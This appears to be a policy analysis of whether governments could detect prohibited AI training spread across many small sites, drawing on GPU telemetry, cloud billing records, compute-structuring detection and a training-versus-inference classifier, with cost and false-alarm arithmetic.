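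A legal threshold such as the EU's counts all the operations used in training, however inefficient the training is. The 34-site run would therefore count as 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, although its model would be no better than one trained in a datacentre with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The last column of the table matters more than the first for a regulator who cares about what models can do.

The cost also depends on connection speed. At 100 megabits per second, distributed training to 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as training in one cluster. The estimated cost falls to $13 million at 1 gigabit per second and rises to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second.

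### Why the length of the run matters

The two-year limit has a large effect on these prices. Rahman takes it from a model of how long a training run can sensibly last. If chips, algorithms and budgets are all improving, a developer who starts later with better tools will overtake one who started early and is still training. The longest sensible run, in years, is

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At present, hardware improves by a factor of 1.37 a year, algorithms by 3 and spending by 3.5. The logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which gives a limit of about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow these rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which extends the limit to 740 days.

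So the low prices apply only if a treaty has already slowed AI progress. If only American datacentre construction were halted, progress would probably stay much faster than under a treaty, and a developer who spent two years on a training run would finish with an outdated model. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months instead would take more than five times as much hardware, because the developer would have less than a fifth of the time and efficiency falls as sites are added. That would raise the cost from $31 million to more than $160 million.

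Rahman says six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds "by wide margins", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures. The 34 sites would need the full two years to do the arithmetic in the table, even at 8-bit precision and 40% of their peak speed, so in six months they would do about a quarter of it. A developer in a hurry could still pass 10^25, but would have to pay for many more sites, and somebody would be more likely to notice them.

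The estimates also go well beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but some scenarios involve 250 times as many copies. Epoch AI uses some of the same research to estimate more simply that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster, and 34 sites would be about 50% efficient, compared with Rahman's 37%. Under either estimate, small sites can pass 10^24 or 10^25, but the price of passing 10^26 is much less certain, as Rahman acknowledges.

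### Would the result be a frontier model?

The figures do not support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The most expensive scenario, at $3.8 billion, yields 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute, which equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 24 times as much. Frontier training compute had recently been growing about fivefold a year, so the gap with the leading models of late 2026 is probably wider.

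The scenario also needs an implausible amount of data. Rahman assumes that the developer never has to use the same text twice, and says this could require tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D (operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens) gives a much higher figure of about 235 trillion tokens for the scenario's 180 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The developer would have to repeat a great deal of text, which improves a model less each time, and the simulator does not account for this.

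Other considerations favour the developer. Algorithms have improved for several years since OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the same compute should now produce a considerably better model, though the leading companies have those algorithms too and keep some of their best ones secret. Rahman also points out that developers often train small models on more data than the ideal balance suggests, because small models are cheaper to run, so χ penalises moderate cases too heavily. But the $3.8 billion model is not a moderate case, because it would train on 51 times the ideal amount of data.

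Finally, the simulator covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and receives rewards for successful attempts. Most of that work is generating attempts, which separate sites can do with only occasional updates. Prime Intellect, a distributed-training start-up, has used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for one model. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of development, more of the process will suit scattered hardware.

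The estimates suggest that a rich evader could build a model clearly better than GPT-4 but clearly worse than the current leaders. Whether that failure is acceptable depends on the moratorium's purpose. Training such a model would exceed the limit in MIRI's treaty many times over, and passing that limit costs only $1.6 million.

### What developers have trained so far

The largest real test is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the start-up Covenant AI released in March. Volunteers trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens over the public internet, in return for rewards through a blockchain (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). At least 70 people or groups took part over the whole run, with an average of 17 contributing to each round. Each needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips.

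Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Compression made the updates 146 times smaller. Rahman's simulator originally used a factor of 16, which suggests that its early assumptions about compression were too pessimistic.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a datacentre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained on different data. Llama 2 is also an old model, released in 2023 (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

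The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half the limit in MIRI's treaty, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than half a percent of California's. It would still have broken the treaty, which requires approval for training above 10^22 FLOP. Each participant's eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, just enough to need registration. The participants did not try to hide the run; they registered on a public blockchain and exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service. So although the run is good evidence that distributed training works, it is very weak evidence that a developer could keep it secret.

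Later projects have announced larger models than Covenant-72B but have not published a larger training run. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model as the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. It may be the largest by number of parameters, but the team stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 700 times less than Covenant-72B. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four connected nodes, but does not say how long it trained. After Covenant's team left the blockchain network that had hosted its run, successors planned a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* later reported that the same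 project was working on a model with 24 billion parameters.

Orion-100B's team split each copy of the model into 16 slices and put each slice on a separate machine, whereas every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model. The machines pass intermediate results from one to the next, which is called pipeline parallelism. During the training phases, they worked about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one building. If this holds up in a full-length run, a single site's memory will no longer limit model size, and much of the penalty that Rahman calls χ could disappear.

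In August, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started a conventional training run for a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives the training data as 18 trillion tokens. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the total compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 racks of NVIDIA hardware over roughly three months. The run uses more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B, but its racks would fit in a small part of an existing datacentre. At the power consumption Epoch AI assumes for such racks, all 11 need about two megawatts, a tenth of the 20-megawatt limit in the Senate's moratorium bill.

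### Who could assemble enough chips

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two practices that policy debates often confuse. They call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates hardware at several sites, as Google does, and "decentralised" when many independent contributors pool their machines and nobody has overall control. Covenant-72B's training was close to decentralised, although a central validator chose which contributions to use.

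Decentralised training projects are limited by their need to attract contributors. The compute in such projects has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. In December 2025, however, their largest completed runs were still a thousand times smaller than the frontier, and catching up would take about five and a half years even if both trends continued. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A training network of that size could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines that maintain Bitcoin are worth around $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade.

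Epoch AI also expects large companies to ignore internet training because they can afford efficient datacentres. Under a moratorium, a company that could no longer lawfully use a large datacentre might accept a threefold increase in cost. It would not need to recruit volunteers, but it would need to buy or keep enough chips without anybody asking what they were for.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute regulation, think this would be difficult. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, that only around a dozen companies own enough datacentre compute for frontier models, even counting several sites together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the hardware went. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and could share that information so that nobody could split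 a run among several providers unnoticed.

This argument is convincing for the largest runs. Rahman's 10^26 scenario needs about 75,000 chips, and a company could not easily buy that many, or remove them from its existing datacentres, without leaving records. The argument is much less convincing for the 10^25 scenario, which needs 544 chips. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at the end of 2025 at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, so even at two H100-equivalents per chip, 544 chips would be less than one part in ten thousand. The Transformer article's further claim that scattered sites would still need conspicuous fibre-optic cables now looks weaker, because Covenant's participants managed with no more than 500 megabits per second down and 110 up.

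Kryś and colleagues also worry about rented chips. They describe "compute structuring", which means splitting a run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies to stay below a threshold, much as money launderers split a large deposit among several banks. Each company would see only a modest customer. The researchers expect regulators to find this hard to detect unless the companies share information, and they say work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly. Monitoring each cloud company's chips in real time would not be enough, because someone would still have to connect the jobs to one another.

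Stopping a run could also be harder than finding part of it. Covenant's system quickly replaced participants who left, and Decoupled DiLoCo keeps training when a site drops out. A regulator who seized a third of the machines might only slow the project down. Kryś and colleagues are particularly concerned about future networks with no central coordinator, which would have no obvious person or server to target.

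However, they do not conclude that compute has stopped mattering. The new methods let a developer use chips in more places but do not reduce the number it needs, and may increase it, because scattered hardware is less efficient. Controls on the sale and export of chips therefore remain useful, and may be more useful against a distributed training run than against a single cluster.

### Better algorithms lower the bar

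Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Rahman cites Ho and colleagues (2024) for the estimate that the computation needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, the same rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After t years, a model that once needed C operations needs C ÷ 3^t.

At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. In three years it will take 3.7 × 10^23, less than volunteers have already used to train Covenant-72B. Rahman estimates that matching the quality of a 10^25 FLOP datacentre run with small sites would currently take hardware worth between $91 million and $441 million. After two years of progress, the $1.6 million arrangement could match that quality, even if chips became no cheaper.

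The rate is uncertain, and the MIT FutureTech comparison suggested that a developer confined to small runs may not benefit fully. A moratorium might also slow the research. If efficiency improved by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under a treaty, the compute needed for a given model would take nearly six years to fall tenfold, compared with about two years at the present rate.

Even slow algorithmic progress means that a threshold fixed in FLOP permits more capable models every year, so the threshold would have to keep falling, as would the treaty's 16-chip limit. But as chips get cheaper, more ordinary products exceed the threshold and their makers ask for a higher one. At the present rate of algorithmic progress, a ninety-day training run that takes 2,600 H100s today would take fewer than a hundred three years from now, few enough that MIRI's researchers expect the cluster would be difficult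 to detect.

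## What a node can report, and how quickly it needs to

A regulator worried about training spread across many sites would want to know what the chips at each site are doing. Datacentres already produce a lot of evidence about this, because their operators need to bill customers and find faults. The evidence ranges from one electricity reading for a whole building to dozens of readings a second from a single server, and several organisations hold it.

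### The signals, from coarse to fine

| Signal | What it shows | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | Roughly how much hardware is running | Electricity company, grid operator, site owner |
| Billing records | Which customer had how many chips, and for how long | Cloud company |
| Network traffic | Which machines are working together | Datacentre operator; internet provider for outside traffic |
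| Chip counters | How busy each chip is, and in what pattern | Whoever runs the machine |
| Count of operations | How much arithmetic each chip has done | Nobody, as a routine record |

Grid operators pay most attention to the largest sites. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, counts a customer as a large load if its demand peaks at 75 megawatts or more at one site (*Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A*, 2025). A site of that size could hold about 54,000 H100s. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has proposed a standard under which grid operators would specify what data they need from "computational load sites", including data for real-time monitoring, according to ERCOT's summary (2026). NERC was still consulting on its proposals this summer, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*.

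European rules reach smaller sites. Datacentres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s, must report their energy use and the volume of data they send and receive (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). Sixteen H100s draw 22 kilowatts, far below either limit. The local electricity company will have a meter reading for them, but the reading would not show that the load was a computer. Even at a known datacentre, power use is an imprecise guide to computing work, because it does not rise in proportion to performance.

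Billing records are more informative. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies keep records for AI regulators, much as banks do for financial regulators, and interviewed six cloud companies about what they already collected. A cloud company knows which chips each customer rented and for how long. That is enough to estimate the most compute the customer could have put into any one model, using the chip-based formula in the European Commission's guidelines. Even a customer who gives a false name can hardly alter the number of hours billed.

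The United States briefly began to use cloud companies in this way. Executive Order 14110 required them to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They did not have to report American customers, who were supposed to report their own runs. Billing records also miss companies that train in their own datacentres, because these companies may not bill themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to apply to this internal use.

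Network traffic helps show which nodes are sharing a job. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to have heavy, regular traffic between its nodes and very little with the internet. In distributed training, however, nodes also share their work over the internet. Participants in the Covenant-72B training run sent updates this way about every 21 minutes, so a regulator looking only for large, isolated clusters would have missed them.

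The chip's own counters give the most detail that operators routinely collect. The nine that Rahman and Tajdari use are:

- the share of time the processor is busy, and the share of time its memory is busy
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the server

Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip. Software can often distinguish training from other work by patterns in the readings. Cloud companies can read the counters even though the virtual machines they rent out hide the customer's software from them. In *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) used only hardware signals to find faults in AI systems, and corrected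 settings that had slowed one model by about 6%.

None of the nine counters measures how many operations a chip has done. The first records only whether the processor was running something, so it can read 100% while the chip works at a fraction of its peak speed. Chips have other counters for the instructions they execute, but reading these can slow a job considerably. Rahman and Tajdari describe a scheme that reads them with an NVIDIA debugging tool and adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours.

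If each chip kept a running total of its operations, a regulator could add up the totals without having to guess utilisation, though the chip would need to prevent its owner from tampering with the total. To learn which model the operations went into, the regulator would still need the customer's code and data, which cloud companies generally cannot inspect without the customer's permission.

### From the chip to the archive

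NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability*, a reference design for AI datacentres, shows how an operator collects these readings:

1. A program on each server reads the counters of every GPU in it.
2. A second program on the same server gathers the readings into batches, adds identifying labels and sends them on.
3. A central gateway filters the data, discards some of it and routes the rest.
4. A buffer holds the data during busy periods, so that a surge from thousands of chips does not overload the databases.
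5. One copy goes to a fast database, which keeps it for a week or two and raises alarms. Another goes to cheaper storage for months or years.

The labels matter because an operator can learn little from a reading of 650 watts without matching it to a chip, a time and a customer's job. Operators also have to compare different kinds of signal. In an example from NVIDIA, one faulty network link slowed a training job for six hours while the GPUs appeared as busy as usual. An inspector who saw only the GPU readings could also misjudge a job.

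If a site came under suspicion in June, an inspector could request its March readings from the long-term archive. But the archive holds only the data that the gateway passed on, and operators have good reasons to thin it out. NVIDIA advises them to watch a short list of measurements, each linked to a particular repair, rather than the hundreds available. An operator that kept only one reading in sixty could destroy evidence without intending to hide anything. A monitoring law would therefore have to specify which readings to keep, how often to take them and how long to store them.

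### One recipient for many owners

Fleet Intelligence, a service that NVIDIA offers to owners of its datacentre GPUs, is the closest existing equivalent to a national monitoring system. A program on each server sends data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. According to Converge Digest, the service is free for owners of the company's recent datacentre chips, and NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that they can check what it collects. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the program sends a description of the machine once, and again if it changes, but sends measurements continuously. A regulator could collect data on the same schedule and store the descriptions in a register of chips.

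The service shows that one organisation can collect readings from many owners. However, NVIDIA describes it as opt-in, and customers install it themselves, so an owner with something to hide can choose not to.

A regulator would also have to cover other manufacturers' chips, whose counters may measure different things, or the same things differently. It would need every owner to use the same format and keep clocks that agreed closely enough to compare readings from separate sites. An operator knows from its own schedule what each machine is supposed to be doing, but a regulator would depend on the owner for that schedule and would have to check it against the readings.

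Missing data would cause more trouble for a regulator than it does for an operator. When a server stops reporting, an operator sends a technician, but a regulator has to decide whether the cause is a fault or an attempt to hide something. If one chip in a thousand stopped reporting on a given day, a regulator responsible for ten million chips would have 10,000 gaps to explain. Nearly all would have innocent causes, so an evader would try to make a deliberate gap look like a breakdown.

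### How much data there would be

Suppose that every chip reports all nine counters once a second, and that each reading takes four bytes. In a day, one chip would produce:

9 × 4 × 86,400 = 3,110,400 bytes

Each chip's readings would come to about 3.1 megabytes a day, roughly the size of a photograph. Ten million chips would produce about 31 terabytes a day, or 11 petabytes a year. Sending the readings continuously would take about 2.9 gigabits per second, less than 1% of the capacity of a single 400-gigabit datacentre link.

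The real figure would be higher, because each message also needs a timestamp, the chip's identity and probably a digital signature. A regulator might also want more signals. Chen and colleagues collected over 700 series of measurements from each server. Ten million chips, at eight per server, would produce about 300 terabytes a day if each series recorded one four-byte reading a second. That is ten times the earlier figure, but a government or a large cloud company could still handle it.

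The sampling rate makes a much bigger difference. Chen and colleagues warn that collecting everything at a high rate can quickly overwhelm a datacentre's storage, and they discard about 40% of their series as redundant. At one million four-byte readings a second, the auditor's electrical probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* would produce about 346 gigabytes per chip per day, or 3.5 million terabytes a day for ten million chips. That is too much to send to a central office, so equipment at the site would have to analyse the signal and report only the result.

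For ordinary counters read once a second, making sure the readings are true and finding the chips that send none are much harder than handling the volume of data.

### How quickly a reading has to arrive

The useful speed of reporting depends on how long a prohibited run takes. If N chips each perform r useful operations per second, a run of C operations takes

t = C ÷ (N × r)

An H100 at about 40% of its peak performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. For 100,000 such chips and the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty, t is 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. The last column of the table assumes the regulator wants at least one report before a tenth of that limit is used up.

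| Chips in the run | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Longest gap between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 2.9 days |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 4 weeks |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 6 months |

These times are approximate. Training at 8-bit precision could halve them. Heim and colleagues assume that 60,000 H100s take ninety days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which implies only about 2 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. At that rate, the times would double. Either way, a cluster of 100,000 chips has to report many times a day under the treaty's limit, while a cluster of 100 could report monthly.

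Distributed training complicates this because the total number of chips in the run matters, not the number at each site. A developer with 1,000 chips spread across 63 small offices could pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month. If each office had to report only every six months, the run could be over long before the first report arrived. The regulator could ask small sites for a brief monthly summary of their chip-hours and internet traffic, and demand more frequent reports from any site that regularly exchanged data resembling training updates. It would also have to shorten the reporting interval as algorithms improved and the limit came down.

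The prospect of a report that arrives after a training run has finished may still deter a company that faces heavy penalties. But by then the company has the model and may have copied it elsewhere. To prevent the model from existing, the report has to arrive in time to stop the run.

Stopping a job can be quick when one organisation controls everything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards, including a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, 100,000 H100s would perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, or about 0.14% of the treaty's limit.

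凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system stops a job. When OpenAI's monitoring software or staff decide to stop one, its identification number goes onto a list. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the list and blocks the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh at every request. If the central system breaks down, the software blocks all requests by default.

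However, the 35 seconds begin only once somebody has decided to intervene. The system also covers only jobs in which a model produces output, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. These include generating attempts for reinforcement learning, but halting model output does not stop all training.

A regulator would be in a much weaker position than OpenAI, which owns or rents the machines and employs the people who give the order. Officials would have to examine the readings, ask the owner for an explanation, perhaps obtain a court order, and then rely on somebody at the site to comply. Software could flag a suspicious job almost at once, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is nearly as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. But if the legal steps take two days, it makes little difference whether the readings arrive after a second or an hour. For the largest clusters, a treaty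 meant to stop runs in time would have to let officials suspend a job first and investigate afterwards.

### Jobs split between providers

Kryś and colleagues worry about compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run among cloud companies. Fast reporting from each datacentre does not solve this problem. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four companies. Each company sees a job of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold, and the run becomes reportable only when somebody combines the four companies' records.

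*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that regulators could detect compute structuring mostly with records that cloud companies already keep. The paper considers three methods of evasion. A developer can train a model for a while at one cloud company, save it, and continue at the next. The developer can also train copies at several companies at once and exchange updates between them, or disguise the work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like inference.

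Their proposal has two stages. In the first, each cloud company compares a job's total compute, speed in operations per second and bandwidth between nodes with set limits. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest setting the total compute limit at 10^24, so that the system detects pieces of a prohibited training run as small as a hundredth of the threshold.

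In the second stage, a central body collects each customer's flagged jobs, under a code instead of a name if necessary. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, an inspector investigates. Heim and colleagues had already pointed out that this kind of comparison requires all providers to keep records in a standard form.

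Seferis and Fist's best argument is that a developer can add fake activity to a training job but cannot remove the arithmetic that training requires. A test based on the amount of compute will therefore catch a large training job however its owner disguises it. It will also catch large jobs that are not training, which Seferis and Fist accept because few customers are big enough to need checking. Rahman and Tajdari, however, think the defence against structuring fails if cloud companies cannot tell what kind of job each customer is running.

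Which of them is right depends heavily on the threshold. Seferis and Fist want to flag any customer whose chips are together fast enough to finish a prohibited run within three or four years. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a limit of three years, that means about 2,600 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025 implies at most 6,000 customers of that size, and inspectors could probably deal with them one by one. For the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the speed test would flag anyone with about 26 chips or more, and there could be nearly 600,000 such customers. The lower limit would also undermine the assumption that fewer than ten cloud companies are large enough to matter, because many small firms can rent out 26 chips. Inspectors would then need a reliable way to tell training from inference before they visited anyone.

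Seferis and Fist note that their method would fail if training needed almost no communication between sites. They thought this unlikely for frontier models, but the distributed runs available to them were from 2023 and 2024 and used models of at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is much larger. Its participants' upload speeds limited each of them to at most about one gigabyte per round, which would probably not stand out among the traffic of ordinary cloud customers. The participants also exchanged updates through a storage service, so a search for data passing directly between two suspicious jobs would have found nothing. The regular timing of the exchanges might still have made them detectable.

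The method also depends on accurate customer records. A developer that rents through a different shell company at each provider will look like several unrelated customers unless the providers find out who owns the shell companies. Heim and colleagues recommend investigating customers the way banks investigate high-risk clients, which is practical for a few hundred very large customers but much less so for hundreds of thousands. These checks cannot detect a developer that owns its chips and keeps them in its own small offices, because no cloud company has a record of it.

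## Telling prohibited training from permitted work

To catch a developer that trains on its own chips, a regulator would have to work out from readings what those chips are doing. Software can now distinguish training from other work quite accurately on NVIDIA hardware, if the readings are genuine. But even a low error rate produces many false alarms across millions of chips, and detecting training does not fully establish that the training is prohibited.

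### The trace that training leaves

Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, which changes the model's parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running a finished model on it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader can shift this energy use around but cannot eliminate it without giving up training.

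However, energy use alone does not identify training, because a chip running inference on three times as much text uses a similar amount of energy. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic does not reliably identify it either. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 deliberately awkward set-ups on an H100, none of which involved training, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Long prompts are particularly hard to distinguish from training because the chip processes many tokens at once while the model reads them (prefill), much as it does in training. The chip behaves quite differently when the model then produces its answer one token at a time (decoding).

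Patterns over time are more informative. During training, a chip's power draw dips briefly at each optimiser update, which depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* identifies this dip as the clearest sign of training. A training cluster's power draw also has a slower rhythm, because all the chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which power falls by about 30% at each pause. Inference servers start and finish customers' requests continually, so their power draw usually has no regular rhythm.

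### From readings to a probability

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses the nine counters listed earlier, read once a second. It works as follows:

1. Software cuts the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long.
2. For each window it calculates 166 summary numbers. These include the average power draw, how much memory use varied, whether a pattern repeats every few seconds, and how closely power and memory use rise and fall together.
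3. A "random forest" of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the summary numbers, which the software has built automatically from labelled examples.
4. The trees' combined verdict gives a probability that the chip was training, and the regulator chooses how high the probability must be to raise an alarm.

A regulator looking for secret training might set that cut-off low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would probably set it higher to avoid bothering honest customers.

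The version meant for practical use has two forests. One separates AI work from everything else, and the other separates training from inference. The second ignores absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so an operator cannot pass off training as inference merely by keeping these at levels typical of inference.

### How well it works

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 of the runs and inference for 352. The other 185 were jobs such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

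The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows from runs it had not been trained on. It detected 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that did not.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways of hiding training and then rebuilt the classifier with examples of them, producing twenty families of disguise in all. The classifier caught every family once it had examples, but a real evader would presumably try something new. The fairer test is therefore to rebuild the classifier without examples of one family and see how much of that family it catches. On this test, average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises that an outsider could devise, and 92.2% when the test also included disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught only 43% to 87% of that second kind.

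One fairly simple disguise from the first round, which required no inside knowledge, still escaped detection about four times in ten when the classifier had no examples of it. A regulator would need to keep collecting new disguises and keep the details of its classifier secret. Secrecy could be awkward under a treaty, since each side would want to examine the tools the other used to monitor it.

Disguising a training run also slows it down. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* measured four methods that reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. At those rates, a run that would normally need 2,600 H100s for ninety days would need between about 3,600 and 8,500 to finish in the same time. Some disguises also increase the power drawn by the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one computer into a household energy meter and found that everything apart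 from the GPU drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work, but 180 to 230 watts under several of the disguises. The GPU's own counters showed none of this extra activity.

The classifier worked best on jobs that used several GPUs at once, catching at least 99.6% of disguised training even when its own training data left out that family of disguise. It could do this because chips that share a training job exchange data in recognisable patterns. But the largest machine in the tests had eight GPUs, so the results provide little direct evidence about a cluster of thousands.

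### Chips the classifier does not know

A scheme that covers "all nodes" depends heavily on how well the classifier transfers from one type of chip to another. When Rahman and Tajdari built it from one type of datacentre chip's readings and applied it to another type of datacentre chip, it was consistently more than 90% accurate. When they built it from a consumer chip's readings and applied it to a datacentre chip, accuracy often fell below 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

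They regard this failure as irrelevant to regulation, because a regulator would collect examples from many kinds of chip. When trained on readings from eight of their nine chip models, the classifier was between 99.8% and 100% accurate on the ninth. This is encouraging, but the ninth was often similar to one of the other eight, because the nine included two versions of the A100 and two of the H100.

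Their answer works well for a scheme limited to a list of datacentre chips from a few manufacturers, but less well for one covering all nodes, which would include gaming computers, workstations and chips that nobody has tested in this way. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA products, and acknowledge that AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon chips would need their own equivalents of the nine counters. A universal scheme would need labelled examples of training and other work from every type of hardware, and new examples when manufacturers released unfamiliar hardware. Until the scheme had examples for a chip, its operators could be collecting readings they couldn't interpret.

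### A million chips

Suppose a regulator monitors one million chips, 1,000 of which are running prohibited training, and the classifier performs as well as it did in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. In a single 30-second window, it would catch 989 of the 1,000. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 999,000, or about 30,600 chips, so only about 3% of the alarms would be real.

The classifier is no worse here than in the original tests, where 97% of its alarms were real. But more than half of the original runs were training, while only one in a thousand of the regulator's chips is being used for it. Because training is so rare among these chips, the classifier's small error rate on all the others produces more false alarms than real ones.

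The example also overstates how useful the classifier would be, because it assumes that nobody trains legally. Most of the rules described earlier would allow smaller training runs. If another 100,000 chips were doing permitted training, the classifier would correctly flag nearly all of them as training, and less than 1% of its alarms would indicate a violation.

| Test | Illegal training caught | Other chips flagged | Alarms that point to a violation |
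|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 989 | 30,600 | 3% |
| One window, with 100,000 chips training legally | 989 | 126,400 | 0.8% |
| Three windows, all flagged, unrelated errors | 967 | 29 | 97% |
| Three windows, all flagged, with one innocent chip in 200 always resembling training | 967 | 5,000 | 16% |

Repeated readings can greatly reduce false alarms, as the third row shows. If errors in different windows were unrelated, the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent chip three times in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000, and the regulator would miss only 22 of the real cases. A regulator that raised an alarm after every suspicious window would have about 88 million false alarms a day.

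### When more readings stop helping

The last row of the table is closer to what happens in practice, because a chip often does the same kind of work for hours. If that work resembles training, the classifier will repeatedly misclassify it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers published with *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* to new recordings. One flagged every window of prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prefill windows but entirely missed one run in which training shared the chip with inference. Some companies have servers that only do prefill. The first classifier would flag such a server constantly, and taking more readings would not clear its owner.

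The work on datacentre power by Kimpson and colleagues shows both the value of repeated readings and their limits. Their software looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training in the electricity supply of a whole building, and gives each five-minute window a score. It then compares the score with those of 5,000 windows without the large training run. If a fraction p of these score at least as high, it multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

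1 ÷ (2√p)

A window with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, and one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, so five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough to trigger it. If the windows at an honest site vary independently, the chance that the site sets off the alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the regulator watches. A regulator monitoring 10,000 such sites would expect no more than ten false alarms in total.

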